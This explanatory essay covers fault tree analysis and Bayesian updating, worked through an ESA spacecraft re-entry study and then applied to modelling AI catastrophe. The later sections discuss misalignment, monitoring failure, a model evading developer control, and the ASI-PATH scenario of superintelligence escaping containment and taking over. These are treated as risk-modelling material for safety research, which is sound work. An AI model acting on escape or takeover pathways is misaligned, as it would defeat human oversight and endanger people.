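# Fault trees and Bayesian updating for catastrophic AI risk

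## Fault trees, belief networks and Bayesian updating

Fault tree analysis estimates how likely an accident is by breaking it down into the smaller events that could cause it. Bayesian updating uses probability theory to revise such estimates as evidence arrives. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have used fault trees for decades, mostly on machines whose parts fail often enough to leave records. A team working with the European Space Agency has combined the two methods to estimate the chance that a spacecraft explodes during re-entry, and some researchers now want comparable models for catastrophes that AI systems might cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) compares two current proposals, one of which uses a network of linked probabilities to set limits on acceptable risk. It is unclear how well the approach would work for AI, because the events that would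 make up an AI catastrophe are rare, they may well occur together, and some of them are found only through tests that developers run on their own systems.

According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis for the US Air Force around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman intercontinental missile. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a company guide for aircraft designers, puts the date at 1962. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that the Minuteman analysts drew only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch. Early in the Apollo project, a risk calculation produced an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back, and NASA largely avoided quantitative risk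 analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The first large-scale use of fault trees was in nuclear power, where the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used them to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor failure. Critics later disputed the study's stated uncertainties, but Jackson and colleagues cite it as an inspiration for work on AI.

### Events, gates and cut sets

The top event is the outcome whose probability the analyst wants to know. The analyst works backwards from it, asking at each step what could immediately have caused the event. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a dry tap. Either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The water company may have shut off the supply, but an analyst who jumps straight to that explanation will miss a faulty valve in between. Intermediate events help to cause the top event and have causes of their own in the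 tree. A primary event is one the analyst gives a probability and does not break down further.

How far down to extend a fault tree is a matter of judgement. In the *Fault Tree Handbook*, written for the US nuclear regulator, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) point out that an analysis of a telephone could go down to its screws, or to its atoms. To calculate a probability, they advise going down to component failures for which data are obtainable.

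Every event in the tree either happens or does not happen on a given trial, such as one flight or one year of operation. Gates join the events. At an AND gate, the higher event happens only if all its causes happen. For example, a spacecraft's electrical bus loses power if both fuel cells and the battery fail. At an OR gate, one cause is enough, as when a hardware fault, a test or a human error leaves a valve closed. Under the rule in Boeing's guide, the analyst uses an OR gate if an event will by itself cause the next higher event. Otherwise, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient and uses an AND gate.

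For two independent causes with probabilities p1 and p2, the arithmetic is short:

- AND gate: p = p1·p2
- OR gate: p = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

The OR formula takes the probability that neither cause happens and subtracts it from 1. Each additional cause adds a factor to both formulas. Both formulas assume that the causes are independent, meaning that one cause happening does not change the probability of another.

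De Persis, Bosque and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks*, the spacecraft study, explain their method on a small tree with four primary events, E1 to E4. An OR gate joins E1 and E2 into the intermediate event E5. An AND gate joins E3 and E4 into E6. The top event, E7, happens if E5 or E6 does, so its probability is

p7 = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3p4).

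Suppose the four primary events have probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. Then E6 has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and p7 = 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.995, or about 0.074.

A minimal cut set is a set of primary events that suffices for the top event but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has three: E1 alone, E2 alone, and E3 together with E4. Analysts often approximate the top event's probability by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which here gives 0.075. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts trials in which more than one cut set occurs, but the error hardly matters when the probabilities are small.

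The cut sets also show which events are most worth preventing. Eliminating E4, the most probable of the four primary events, would only reduce p7 from 0.074 to 0.069, because E4 does no harm without E3. Eliminating E2, which is half as probable as E4, would reduce p7 to 0.025.

Fault trees often appear alongside event trees and bow-tie diagrams. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, through the success or failure of each safeguard, to the possible outcomes. A bow-tie diagram puts the undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The connecting lines show the barriers, which are the safeguards that must fail before harm can follow.

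### From fault tree to belief network

A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a graph of events in which arrows run from cause to effect, without loops. Each event has a table listing its probability under every combination of its direct causes. Bobbio, Portinale and colleagues (2001) showed in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems* that any fault tree maps directly into such a network. Portinale and Bobbio (1999) set out the steps in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*. Each primary event becomes a node with no incoming arrows and keeps its own probability. Each gate, together with the event it produces, becomes another node, and the arrows follow the lines of the tree. The table for an AND gate gives that event a probability of 1 if all its causes have happened and 0 otherwise. For an OR gate, the probability is 0 only if none of the causes has happened.

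When a fault tree is converted to a belief network, a primary event that appears in several places in the tree must become a single node. *Fault Trees and Belief Networks in Risk Modelling* (Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova, 2017) contains an error that shows why. In its sample tree, an event with a probability of 0.03 sits under two different OR gates, whose outputs feed an AND gate. The paper multiplies the two outputs as if they were independent, and gets 0.002 for the AND gate and 0.02 for the top event. But the shared event triggers both OR gates at once, so the probability is about 0.03 for the AND gate and about 0.05 for the top event, more than twice the paper's figure.

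So far the network only reproduces the tree, but the analyst can now change it in ways that a standard fault tree does not allow. The analyst can replace the zeros and ones in the tables with probabilities in between. Portinale and Bobbio give the example of an industrial controller that has two power supplies and can sometimes borrow a third from other equipment. If the spare is available 30% of the time, losing both main supplies brings the system down with a probability of 0.7 instead of 1. The analyst can also add arrows between events that a fault tree would treat as independent. For example, a power supply that fails through over-voltage may damage the processor it feeds, so an arrow runs from the power supply to the processor.

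Belief networks can represent shared causes in the same way. Stamatelatos and colleagues mention a set of identical valves that one manufacturing defect could disable together. Such a defect is a common cause, a condition that makes several primary events more likely. It can have its own node in the network, with an arrow to each valve. Portinale and Bobbio regard the assumption of independence as the major weak point of fault tree analysis. Adding nodes for common causes is the main way a belief network addresses this weakness, but someone has to supply the extra probabilities.

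A network also supports reasoning in both directions. Portinale, in *Bayesian Belief Networks in Reliability*, a tutorial for engineers, distinguishes predictive inference, from cause to effect, from diagnostic inference, from effect back to cause. Calculating p7 from the primary events is prediction. For diagnosis, suppose that the top event of the four-event tree has occurred and nobody yet knows why. By Bayes' rule, the probability of E2 given E7 is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of E7. Since E2 always leads to E7, that is 0.05 / 0.074, or about 0.68. The same rule gives the other three:

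| Primary event | Probability beforehand | Probability once the top event has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| E2 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
| E3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| E4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

E2 and E3 have the same prior probability but very different posterior probabilities, because E2 can cause the top event alone, while E3 can cause it only in combination with another event.

Portinale and Bobbio find a similar effect in the controller, which processes a signal in three parallel channels and takes the majority result. After 400,000 hours of operation, the system has a failure probability of 0.22 and each processor has one of 0.175. If the system is known to have failed, the probability for each processor rises to 0.384. Before the failure is known, an input unit is slightly more likely to be faulty than an output unit (0.106 against 0.093), but afterwards the output unit is more likely to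 be faulty (0.204 against 0.172), because the controller has more redundancy on the input side.

### Putting a distribution on a probability

All of these calculations treat the probabilities of the primary events as known. An analyst who writes 0.05 for E2 may be relying on a thousand trials or only a hunch, and the number looks the same either way. Bayesian methods treat the probability as an unknown quantity and describe beliefs about it with a distribution. This distribution is called the prior before the evidence is taken into account and the posterior afterward.

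The beta distribution is the usual prior for an unknown probability p. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) for p between 0 and 1, and its mean is a/(a + b). The parameters a and b act roughly like counts of past trials with and without the event, and the distribution narrows as their sum grows. Training material from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses Beta(0.957, 190) for the probability that a piece of equipment fails to start. This prior has a mean of about 0.005 and is roughly equivalent to evidence from 191 earlier attempts.

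Now suppose that the event happens k times in n trials, with the same p each time and with no trial influencing another. The likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence under a given value of p, and here it is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. Since both expressions are powers of p and of 1 − p, the exponents add up, and

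Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

With a convenient prior, the analyst only has to count to update it. The statistics text *Inferring a Binomial Probability via Exact Mathematical Analysis* notes that a distribution from the family that makes this possible may not match what the analyst believes.

If E2 has a Beta(1, 19) prior, its mean is 0.05, as before, but the central 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.001 to 0.18, so the prior is weak. After twenty trials without the event, the posterior is Beta(1, 39), with a mean of 0.025 and a 95% interval whose upper limit is about 0.09. If the other three primary events keep their old values, p7 falls from 0.074 to 0.049. If E2 had happened once in those twenty trials, the posterior would have been Beta(2, 38). Its mean would still be 0.05, because one event in twenty matches the prior mean, but the distribution would be narrower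 than the prior.

Uncertainty about whether E2 will happen on the next trial is different from uncertainty about the value of p2. The first would remain even if everyone knew that p2 was exactly 0.05, just as the next roll of a fair die is uncertain, but evidence can settle the second. The priors Beta(1, 19) and Beta(50, 950) have the same mean, so both give the event a probability of 0.05 on the next trial, but the second places 95% of its weight between about 0.037 and 0.064. If the event happens once, the probability for the following trial rises to 0.095 under the first prior and only to 0.051 under the second. How much a single incident should change an estimate of 5% therefore depends on how concentrated the prior is around that value.

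De Persis and colleagues build this second uncertainty into the network by adding a node for each of the unknown probabilities p1 to p4, with an arrow to the corresponding event. The top event's probability, p7, then has a distribution too. This distribution rarely has a simple formula, so they approximate it by simulation. They draw a value for each of the four probabilities from its prior, calculate p7, and repeat the process, 10,000 times in their illustration. The resulting spread of p7 values is the initial risk assessment, before any trials.

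## The method used for spacecraft re-entry

De Persis and colleagues developed their method for the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), an uncrewed craft that ESA built to supply the International Space Station. At the end of each mission, the vehicle took on waste, undocked and made a controlled dive into the atmosphere. Most of it would burn up, and any surviving pieces would fall into a remote part of the South Pacific. ESA launched five ATVs between 2008 and 2014. According to ESA's *ATV 1 reentry* (2015), the first, Jules Verne, entered the upper atmosphere on 29 September 2008 at an altitude of 120 km and broke up at 75 km. The remaining fragments reached the Pacific about 12 minutes later.

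A spacecraft could explode during re-entry, for instance because leftover fuel heated up, and scatter debris over land. Failure records from normal operation were of little help in estimating the chance of this. De Persis (2017), in *A risk assessment tool for highly energetic break-up events*, the doctoral thesis from which the fault tree comes, points out that a re-entering spacecraft is under conditions its designers never considered. NASA launched a series of spacecraft in the 1970s just to study how they broke up, but little research was done on destructive re-entry for almost forty years afterwards. The estimate therefore had to start from engineers' judgement and be corrected with data from a handful of flights.

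### The tree and the experts

The tree has eleven primary events, in three groups that match the expertise of the engineers:

- Propellant: valve leakage (E1), tank destruction (E2) and pipe rupture (E3), any of which can lead to a chemical reaction between propellant and air.
- Other causes: the burst of a pressure vessel (E4), and a reaction between hypergolic propellants (E5), which ignite on contact with each other.
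- Batteries: over-pressure, short circuit, corrosion, over-discharge, over-temperature and cell degradation (E6 to E11), any of which can burst a battery cell.

Every gate is an OR gate, so any one of the eleven events is enough to destroy the spacecraft. The tree contains no barrier that might hold after something has gone wrong. The probability of an explosion is

p = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p11).

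The reaction with air and the burst of a battery cell are intermediate events and do not affect this formula. De Persis and colleagues keep them in the tree because an observer might be able to see them during a re-entry when the primary events cannot be seen.

The experts had little time and experience of putting numbers on their beliefs, so the questions had to be easy. For each group of events, the expert chose a "cornerstone", the primary event whose probability they were most confident about, and gave a range for that probability. The range was 0.01 to 0.04 for valve leakage, 0.005 to 0.02 for the burst of a pressure vessel and 0.014 to 0.055 for battery over-pressure. The expert then compared the events in the group two at a time, choosing from nine answers that ran from "absolutely less probable" through "equally probable" to "absolutely more probable".

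Each answer has a score. Equally probable events score 1, and the other scores run from 0.17 to 2.55. An event's weight w is the geometric mean of its scores against the other events in its group. If the cornerstone has weight w_c and the range (L, U), then another event with weight w gets the range

(w/w_c) × (L, U),

with the upper end capped at 1. The last step is to find a beta distribution that has this range as its central 95% interval.

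In the propellant group, for example, the expert considered valve leakage and pipe rupture equally probable, and each moderately more probable than tank destruction. "Moderately more" scores 1.04 and "moderately less" scores 0.53. The weight of valve leakage is the square root of 1.04 × 1.00, or 1.02, and that of tank destruction is 0.53, so the range for tank destruction, 0.005 to 0.02, is about half as high as the range for valve leakage. The expert on the other causes judged a burst pressure vessel strongly more probable than a hypergolic reaction, so the range for the reaction is about 4.4 times lower. The battery expert judged all six battery events equally likely, so they all received the same prior.

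The comparisons are quick to make, but they cannot express large differences in probability. The scores run only from 0.17 to 2.55, so no event's range can be more than 15 times as high as another's in the same group. An expert who thinks one cause is a thousand times less likely than another cannot record that. The result also depends on how many comparisons the expert makes. In an illustration with four primary events, the mean probability of the top event is 0.088 if the expert compares every pair and 0.097 if the expert compares each event only with the cornerstone.

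De Persis and colleagues obtain a mean explosion probability of 0.17 from the eleven priors, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.24. However, their beta distributions do not fit the experts' ranges. For example, the prior for valve leakage is Beta(2.06, 134.4), whose central 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.041, while the expert's range started at 0.01. *Prior Robustness for Bayesian implementation of the Fault Tree Analysis* (Joshi, Ruggeri and Wilson, 2018) analysed an earlier version of the same tree and fitted the same range with Beta(8.3, 360), which does match it. If all the priors fitted the experts' ranges this closely, the mean explosion probability would be about 0.23 instead of 0.17.

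### From observations to a likelihood

If an observer records every event in the tree, the likelihood is the product of one factor for each primary event, p_i if it happened and 1 − p_i if it did not. The intermediate events and the top event add no information, because the gates determine them from the primary events. A record that contradicts the gates has a likelihood of zero.

A re-entry seldom gives such a complete record. For an incomplete one, the analyst lists every combination of values that the unobserved events could have had, discards the combinations that contradict the gates, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. De Persis and colleagues show this on the four-event tree described earlier, in which E6 happens only if E3 and E4 both do. Suppose the observer knows that E1 did not happen and that E3 and E6 did. The two observed primary events contribute (1 − p1)p3. E2 and E4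 are unobserved, and since E6 requires E4, only two combinations are possible: E4 without E2, and E4 with E2. Their probabilities are (1 − p2)p4 and p2p4, which add up to p4. The likelihood is therefore

(1 − p1)p3p4.

The gates imply that E4 happened, which fills one gap in the observation. The expression no longer contains E2, so the observation does not change beliefs about p2.

This procedure also works when one event feeds into several others, as a common cause does, but it becomes slow when many events are unobserved. Each unobserved event doubles the number of combinations, so ten of them give 1,024. The paper also gives a faster method that builds the likelihood step by step from the observed events. That method is for trees in which every event feeds into only one other, so it can't handle common causes.

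The likelihood generally no longer has the form that lets an analyst update a beta distribution by counting, so De Persis and colleagues approximate the posterior by simulation. One option is importance sampling, which draws many sets of probabilities from the prior and weights each set by its likelihood. The other is a Metropolis sampler, which repeatedly proposes a small random change to the probabilities and accepts or rejects it by a rule that keeps the sampler mostly where the posterior is high. They used the Metropolis sampler for their simulations on the four-event tree, and the accompanying software also uses this type of sampling.

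The ATV data consist of five re-entries, all recorded as free of explosions. The published posterior has a mean of 0.10, about 40% lower than the prior mean. Its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.25, which is wider than the prior interval. De Persis and colleagues attribute the extra width to a partial conflict between the data and the experts' opinion.

### Checking the published posterior

This posterior can be checked without any simulation. In a tree with only OR gates, a flight without an explosion is a flight on which none of the eleven primary events happened. Five such flights have the likelihood

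(1 − p1)^5 (1 − p2)^5 … (1 − p11)^5,

which splits into a separate factor for each event. Each prior Beta(a, b) simply becomes Beta(a, b + 5), and the eleven probabilities remain independent. The mean probability of no explosion is then the product of the eleven means of 1 − p_i.

The table shows the calculation with the priors that De Persis and colleagues list. The last column repeats it with an error that explains the published mean.

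| Primary event | Prior | Prior mean | Mean after five safe flights | Mean after five safe flights, with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve leakage, pipe rupture (each) | Beta(2.06, 134.4) | 0.0151 | 0.0146 | 0.0076 |
| Tank destruction | Beta(1.73, 237.7) | 0.0072 | 0.0071 | 0.0030 |
| Pressure vessel burst | Beta(1.72, 246.2) | 0.0069 | 0.0068 | 0.0029 |
| Hypergolic reaction | Beta(1.65, 1078.5) | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 |
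| Six battery events (each) | Beta(2.70, 113.7) | 0.0232 | 0.0222 | 0.0142 |
| Explosion | | 0.1705 | 0.1645 | 0.102 |

The correct posterior mean is

1 − (1 − 0.0146)² (1 − 0.0071)(1 − 0.0068)(1 − 0.0015)(1 − 0.0222)⁶ ≈ 0.1645.

The standard deviation falls from 0.032 to 0.031. Five safe flights should therefore have lowered the estimate by less than 4% and made it slightly more precise.

A change this small is expected with these priors. The prior for the explosion probability has about the same mean and spread as a Beta(23, 113) distribution, so it carries as much weight as 136 earlier flights. It would take nearly a hundred flights without an explosion to bring the mean down to 0.10. The five flights are also consistent with the experts' opinion, since the chance of five safe re-entries in a row was about 40% under the prior.

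The error is in the rule that the sampler uses to accept or reject a step. The sampler works on the logit scale, λ = log(p/(1 − p)), which runs from minus infinity to infinity, so that no step can take a probability below 0 or above 1. From the current probabilities **p** it proposes new ones, **p***, by adding a random amount to each λ. According to the paper, it accepts them with probability

min{1, π(**p***)L(**p***) / [π(**p**)L(**p**)]},

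where π is the prior density and L the likelihood.

This rule would be right if the steps were symmetric in p, but they are symmetric in λ. Near a probability p, a small step in λ changes p by p(1 − p) times the size of the step, so converting a density over p into a density over λ requires multiplying it by p(1 − p). The printed ratio is therefore missing a factor of p*(1 − p*) / [p(1 − p)] for every primary event.

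Leaving the factor out has the same effect as dividing the prior by p(1 − p), which lowers both exponents of a beta density by 1 and so turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a − 1, b − 1). If the parameters are read as counts of imaginary past trials, this removes one trial with the event and one without it. The prior for valve leakage has about 134 trials without the event but only 2.06 with it, so the change cuts the mean roughly in half. Over the whole tree, the mean probability of an explosion after five safe flights becomes 0.102, which agrees with the published 0.10.

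Other results in the paper show the same error. In one simulation, De Persis and colleagues generated artificial flights with an explosion probability of 0.171, equal to the prior mean, and averaged the posterior means over 100 data sets. With one flight per data set, the average was 0.106. Correct updating could not have produced this, because one safe flight lowers the mean only to 0.169 and one explosion raises it to 0.177. The mean under the altered priors, before any data, is 0.106. Another simulation used the four-event tree, uniform Beta(1, 1) priors and 40 fully observed trials. The lowest possible posterior mean for p1 is then 0.024, from the Beta(1, 41) posterior that results if E1 never happens, but the published average is 0.021. So the factor was almost certainly missing from the program as well as the printed formula.

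The missing factor does not explain the width of the published interval. The altered priors give a standard deviation of 0.026 after five flights, whereas the paper's simulations with five flights give about 0.06. The standard deviation would be roughly 0.06 if the six battery probabilities rose and fell together, but the paper assumes that they are independent, and the cause may be something else.

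Joshi and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the later paper, used importance sampling, which does not need the extra factor. With a made-up record of three flights and one explosion, they found that the posterior was almost identical to the prior. Even after ten flights with one explosion, it had moved only slightly. This agrees with the corrected calculation. The later paper seems to have no journal version or published correction, although the same four researchers, Wilson, De Persis and colleagues (2021), have a one-page item in that year's European Safety and Reliability Conference proceedings.

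### What observing the causes adds

ESA and NASA spent heavily to observe the first ATV's re-entry, using cameras and spectroscopic instruments on two aircraft. Nobody did this for the other four. De Persis and colleagues used their model to test whether more such campaigns would have improved the risk estimate. They simulated 1, 5, 20 and 100 flights and compared three observers: one who sees only whether the vehicle explodes, one who also sees the intermediate events, and one who sees everything. With five flights, the average standard deviation of the posterior was 0.060 for all three. They concluded that detailed observation has little benefit for quantifying this risk, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as measuring the size and speed of the fragments.

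The missing factor affects these figures, but the conclusion follows from the tree. If a flight has no explosion, an observer on the ground knows that none of the eleven causes occurred, so the aircraft provide no further information. The cause is in doubt only when there is an explosion, and under the prior about 83% of flights have none.

That exception may have been relevant to the first ATV. De Persis reports that analysis of the recordings found two explosions, 35 seconds apart, and that a hypergolic propellant triggered the first. Yet the later paper counts all five re-entries as free of explosions and does not explain the difference. It may be using a narrower definition, since it describes the top event as an unexpected explosion. If the first flight does count as an explosion of unknown cause, the correct posterior mean is 0.172 instead of 0.1645. If the engineers can also establish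 that the hypergolic reaction (E5) alone was the cause, the mean is 0.165. The prior for E5 is equivalent to data from more than a thousand flights, so one occurrence raises its mean only from 0.0015 to 0.0024, while the other ten causes are each credited with another flight without incident. In this case, knowing the cause changes the result about as much as knowing that an explosion occurred.

AND gates make detailed observation much more valuable. Consider an accident that happens only if both E3 and E4 do, with a uniform prior on the probability of each. Suppose that in 40 trials E3 happens twice and E4 four times, but never together. An observer who knows only that there was no accident cannot tell whether both causes are rare or only one is. This observer's posterior for the probability of an accident has a mean of 0.018 and a standard deviation of 0.020. An observer who sees the causes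 can update each probability separately, to Beta(3, 39) and Beta(5, 37). Their product has a mean of 0.0085 and a standard deviation of 0.006, which is less than a third of the first observer's.

The six occasions on which one cause happened without the other are precursors, events that complete only part of a path to the top event. They provide the additional information. But the second observer has never seen the two causes happen together, and assumes they are independent when multiplying their probabilities. If E3 makes E4 more likely, the figure of 0.0085 is too low, and the small standard deviation does not reflect this error.

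How much detailed observation improves the estimate for the top event also depends on where the AND gate is. In simulations on the four-event tree, with 40 trials and uniform priors, full observation reduced the average standard deviation for p3 from 0.258 to 0.033. For the top event, the average standard deviation was 0.038 with or without full observation. E3 and E4 together account for only 0.005 of the top event's true probability of 0.074, so knowing p3 and p4 more precisely barely improves the estimate for the top event. Detailed observation is most useful where every important path to the accident passes through an AND gate, as in a system with several barriers.

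### Six conditions for the update

Even with the sampler corrected, the posterior is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The update requires six conditions, most of which are problematic in the re-entry study.

1. The events are definable. An observer with full information must be able to say of each event, on each trial, whether it happened. The first ATV shows how this can go wrong even with a physical event like an explosion: the same re-entry had two explosions in one account and none in the other.

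2. The tree is complete, meaning that it includes every path to the top event. A missing cause makes the estimate too low, and any accident that it produces will count as evidence for the causes that are in the tree. De Persis acknowledges that the list of events put to the experts was not exhaustive. The version that Joshi and colleagues used has two more battery events, chemical reactions and overcharging. If these had the same prior as the other six, the prior mean for an explosion would be 0.209 instead of 0.171.

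3. The priors are meaningful, in that they express what somebody knows about the events. When data are scarce, errors in the priors pass almost unchanged into the posterior. Joshi and colleagues allowed each prior's cumulative distribution to be off by up to 0.15 at any point, and the most likely value for the top event moved by about 0.05 in each direction. For the ATV, the choice of beta distributions to represent the experts' ranges makes a difference of about 0.06 to the estimate, ten times the effect of all five flights. Some of the experts also told De Persis that it was unusual for them to guess about such extreme conditions.

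4. The primary events are independent given their probabilities. If someone revealed the true values of p1 to p11, learning that one event had happened on a flight should not change the chance of another on the same flight. This is doubtful for the batteries, because a short circuit can overheat a cell. The experts themselves said that dependencies between the events made the pairwise comparisons difficult. The calculation also treats the eleven unknown probabilities as independent of each other, although one shared probability for the six battery events would give a different posterior.

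5. The trials are repeated trials of the same system. The formula Beta(a, b + 5) assumes that p1 to p11 were the same on all five flights and that no flight influenced another. De Persis states plainly that atmospheric re-entries are not repeatable, since spacecraft differ and a slight change of trajectory can greatly alter the conditions. A series of near-identical vehicles such as the ATV is about as close as spaceflight comes to repetition. The thesis proposes that before each re-entry the experts should rate how far every event's probability departs from that of a standard flight, and that the analyst should weight the data accordingly. The later paper leaves this step out and treats the five flights as equivalent.

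6. Recording does not depend on what happened. The likelihood for an incomplete record treats a gap as uninformative, which is right only if the data are missing at random: given what is on record, the chance that an event goes unrecorded must not depend on whether it happened. In the four-event simulations this holds by design, because the computer hides each event with a probability of one half. Real instruments are less obliging. Discussing a companion model of the fragments, De Persis notes that the missing observations have technical causes, including the cameras' field of view, their resolution and saturated images. A camera pointing the wrong way may miss an event for reasons unconnected with it, but an image can saturate because an explosion was bright, and then the gap is itself evidence of the explosion.

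## Defining the top event and the primary events of an AI catastrophe

The first of the six conditions is that the events in the tree are definable. For a spacecraft, engineers can usually meet it by naming a part and a way in which the part fails. Much of the vocabulary of AI risk describes tendencies and lasting conditions, which do not happen on any particular date. A good primary event meets three criteria:

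- An observer with full information could say whether it happened.
- It has a stated trial, so that a probability of 0.1 means one in ten of something definite.
- An expert can estimate its probability without having to estimate the other events at the same time.

"Propellant valve leakage", from the re-entry tree, does well on all three. The trial is one re-entry. Whether propellant escaped is a physical fact, although engineers have to agree on how much seepage counts as a leak. The expert estimated its probability without needing to consider the batteries.

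"The model is misaligned" is a poor choice of event for a fault tree. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from an event and its consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of the agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Misalignment is a hazard under this scheme. It may last as long as the model does, and there is no separate trial in which it either occurs or doesn't.

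The event "the model is misaligned" is also hard to estimate separately. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defines alignment fairly narrowly, considering only whether a system would seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it would actually meet in use. Even alignment in this sense depends on the system's capabilities and circumstances, including any monitoring, as well as its objectives. The same model might count as aligned under strict monitoring and misaligned under lax monitoring, so an expert cannot estimate the probability of this event without also considering "monitoring fails".

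Treating a lasting condition as a repeated event also gives the wrong probability. Suppose that a new model has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned model has a 2% chance of attempting something seriously harmful each week. The chance of an attempt in any one week is then 1%. An analyst who treats misalignment as a fresh event each week will calculate a 63% chance of at least one attempt in 100 weeks. But the model is either misaligned the whole time or not at all, so the right figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100), or 43%. A belief network can handle this with a single misalignment node that influences every week. In a simple fault tree, it is easier to use an event that misalignment might cause, such as an attempted harmful action.

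"Monitoring fails" is not a well-defined event until the analyst specifies the occasions on which monitoring could fail. The monitoring of a large AI service probably misses something every day, so the probability of at least one failure in a year is close to 1. The tree should instead use the probability that monitoring fails when a harmful action is already under way. Nuclear engineers similarly count failures to start per attempt to start the equipment. Under this definition, a year without a harmful action provides no data, so nobody can check whether monitoring would have failed that year.

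### Threshold, time span and scope

The top event needs a definition too, since "catastrophe" covers harms of very different sizes. California's SB 53 (2025), a law that requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, has a fairly precise one. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

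- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

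An observer could count the casualties and add up the damage, but would find it harder to decide whether the model "materially contributed", for example if an attacker used it for one step of a plan and could have done that step more slowly without it. Because the harm must come from a single incident, one theft of $2 billion would meet the threshold, but a hundred unconnected thefts of $20 million each would not.

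The casualty threshold for a catastrophe is a choice. California's final law sets it at more than 50 people, while an earlier draft set it at more than 100, according to the State Assembly's analysis. Chin's definition of a catastrophic risk gives as examples severe disruption to the global social and political order or several million deaths, which is tens of thousands of times California's threshold. A higher threshold lowers the probability of the top event and also changes the fault tree. A cyberattack on one bank could cost $1 billion, but an attack that killed millions would need several more things to go wrong, each a separate input to an AND gate.

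Whether loss of control is itself a catastrophe is a separate question. Under SB 53, a model that evades its developer's control has not caused a catastrophe unless enough people are hurt or enough property is damaged. Barrett and Baum (2017) do not define "catastrophe" in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, but they assume that an AI becoming able to dominate the world is not catastrophic in itself. They call this assumption contestable and do not endorse it. Carlsmith gives a 95% probability that permanent, unintended disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This estimate is largely a moral judgement that no record of incidents could settle.

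The time span can change the estimate as much as the threshold does. A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over ten years and 14% over fifty, if it stays constant and the years are independent. Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% by 2070 would be about 0.1% a year if spread evenly, although he does not expect it to be. Getting through one period is also little evidence of safety in the next. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The review suggests that this framing biases estimates downwards.

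The analyst also has to decide whose systems the tree covers. A tree for one model leaves out harm that several models cause together. A tree for one developer suits a law like SB 53, which places duties on developers, and it matches the records that a company can keep. If ten developers each had an independent risk of 0.3% a year, their combined risk would be about 3% a year. A tree for the whole world would need more than this sum, because systems from different developers can interact. Chin notes that nobody can trace some harms involving several AI agents to a single agent.

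### The branches of ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH model is a fault tree for one kind of AI catastrophe. The scenario begins with a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. Repeated improvement, or "takeoff", produces an artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more intelligent than humans in all respects. The ASI then gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The model does not cover people misusing a weaker system.

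The top three layers contain only AND gates:

- **An ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage**
  - Superintelligence from takeoff is possible
  - Someone creates a seed AI
  - Containment fails
- **The ASI's actions are unsafe**
  - Human attempts to make its goals safe fail
  - The AI does not make its own goals safe
  - Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely

The branch for creating a seed AI is mostly OR gates. The seed AI may have a novel design, emulate a whole human brain, or be of some other kind. A novel design may be an artificial general intelligence, a specialist in AI research that is below human level at most other things, a system partly based on the brain, or something else. Whole brain emulation has an AND gate because it requires all three of these steps: scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form, and running the simulation.

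The containment branch covers both limits on takeoff and containment of the finished superintelligence. Takeoff limits can fail during a fast ("hard") or slow ("soft") takeoff. In either case, the cause may be more hardware, better hardware or better software. Containment of the superintelligence fails if the developers don't use any or if the superintelligence escapes.

The gate that joins takeoff limits and superintelligence containment is unclear. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either of these fails, which is an OR gate. They then restate this as requiring both that the AI takes off and that nobody contains the result, which is an AND gate. The second version fits their definition of containment, since a superintelligence that takes off but stays contained has no strategic advantage. If each safeguard had an independent 10% chance of failing, the probability that containment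 fails would be 0.01 with the AND gate and 19 times as high, 0.19, with the OR gate.

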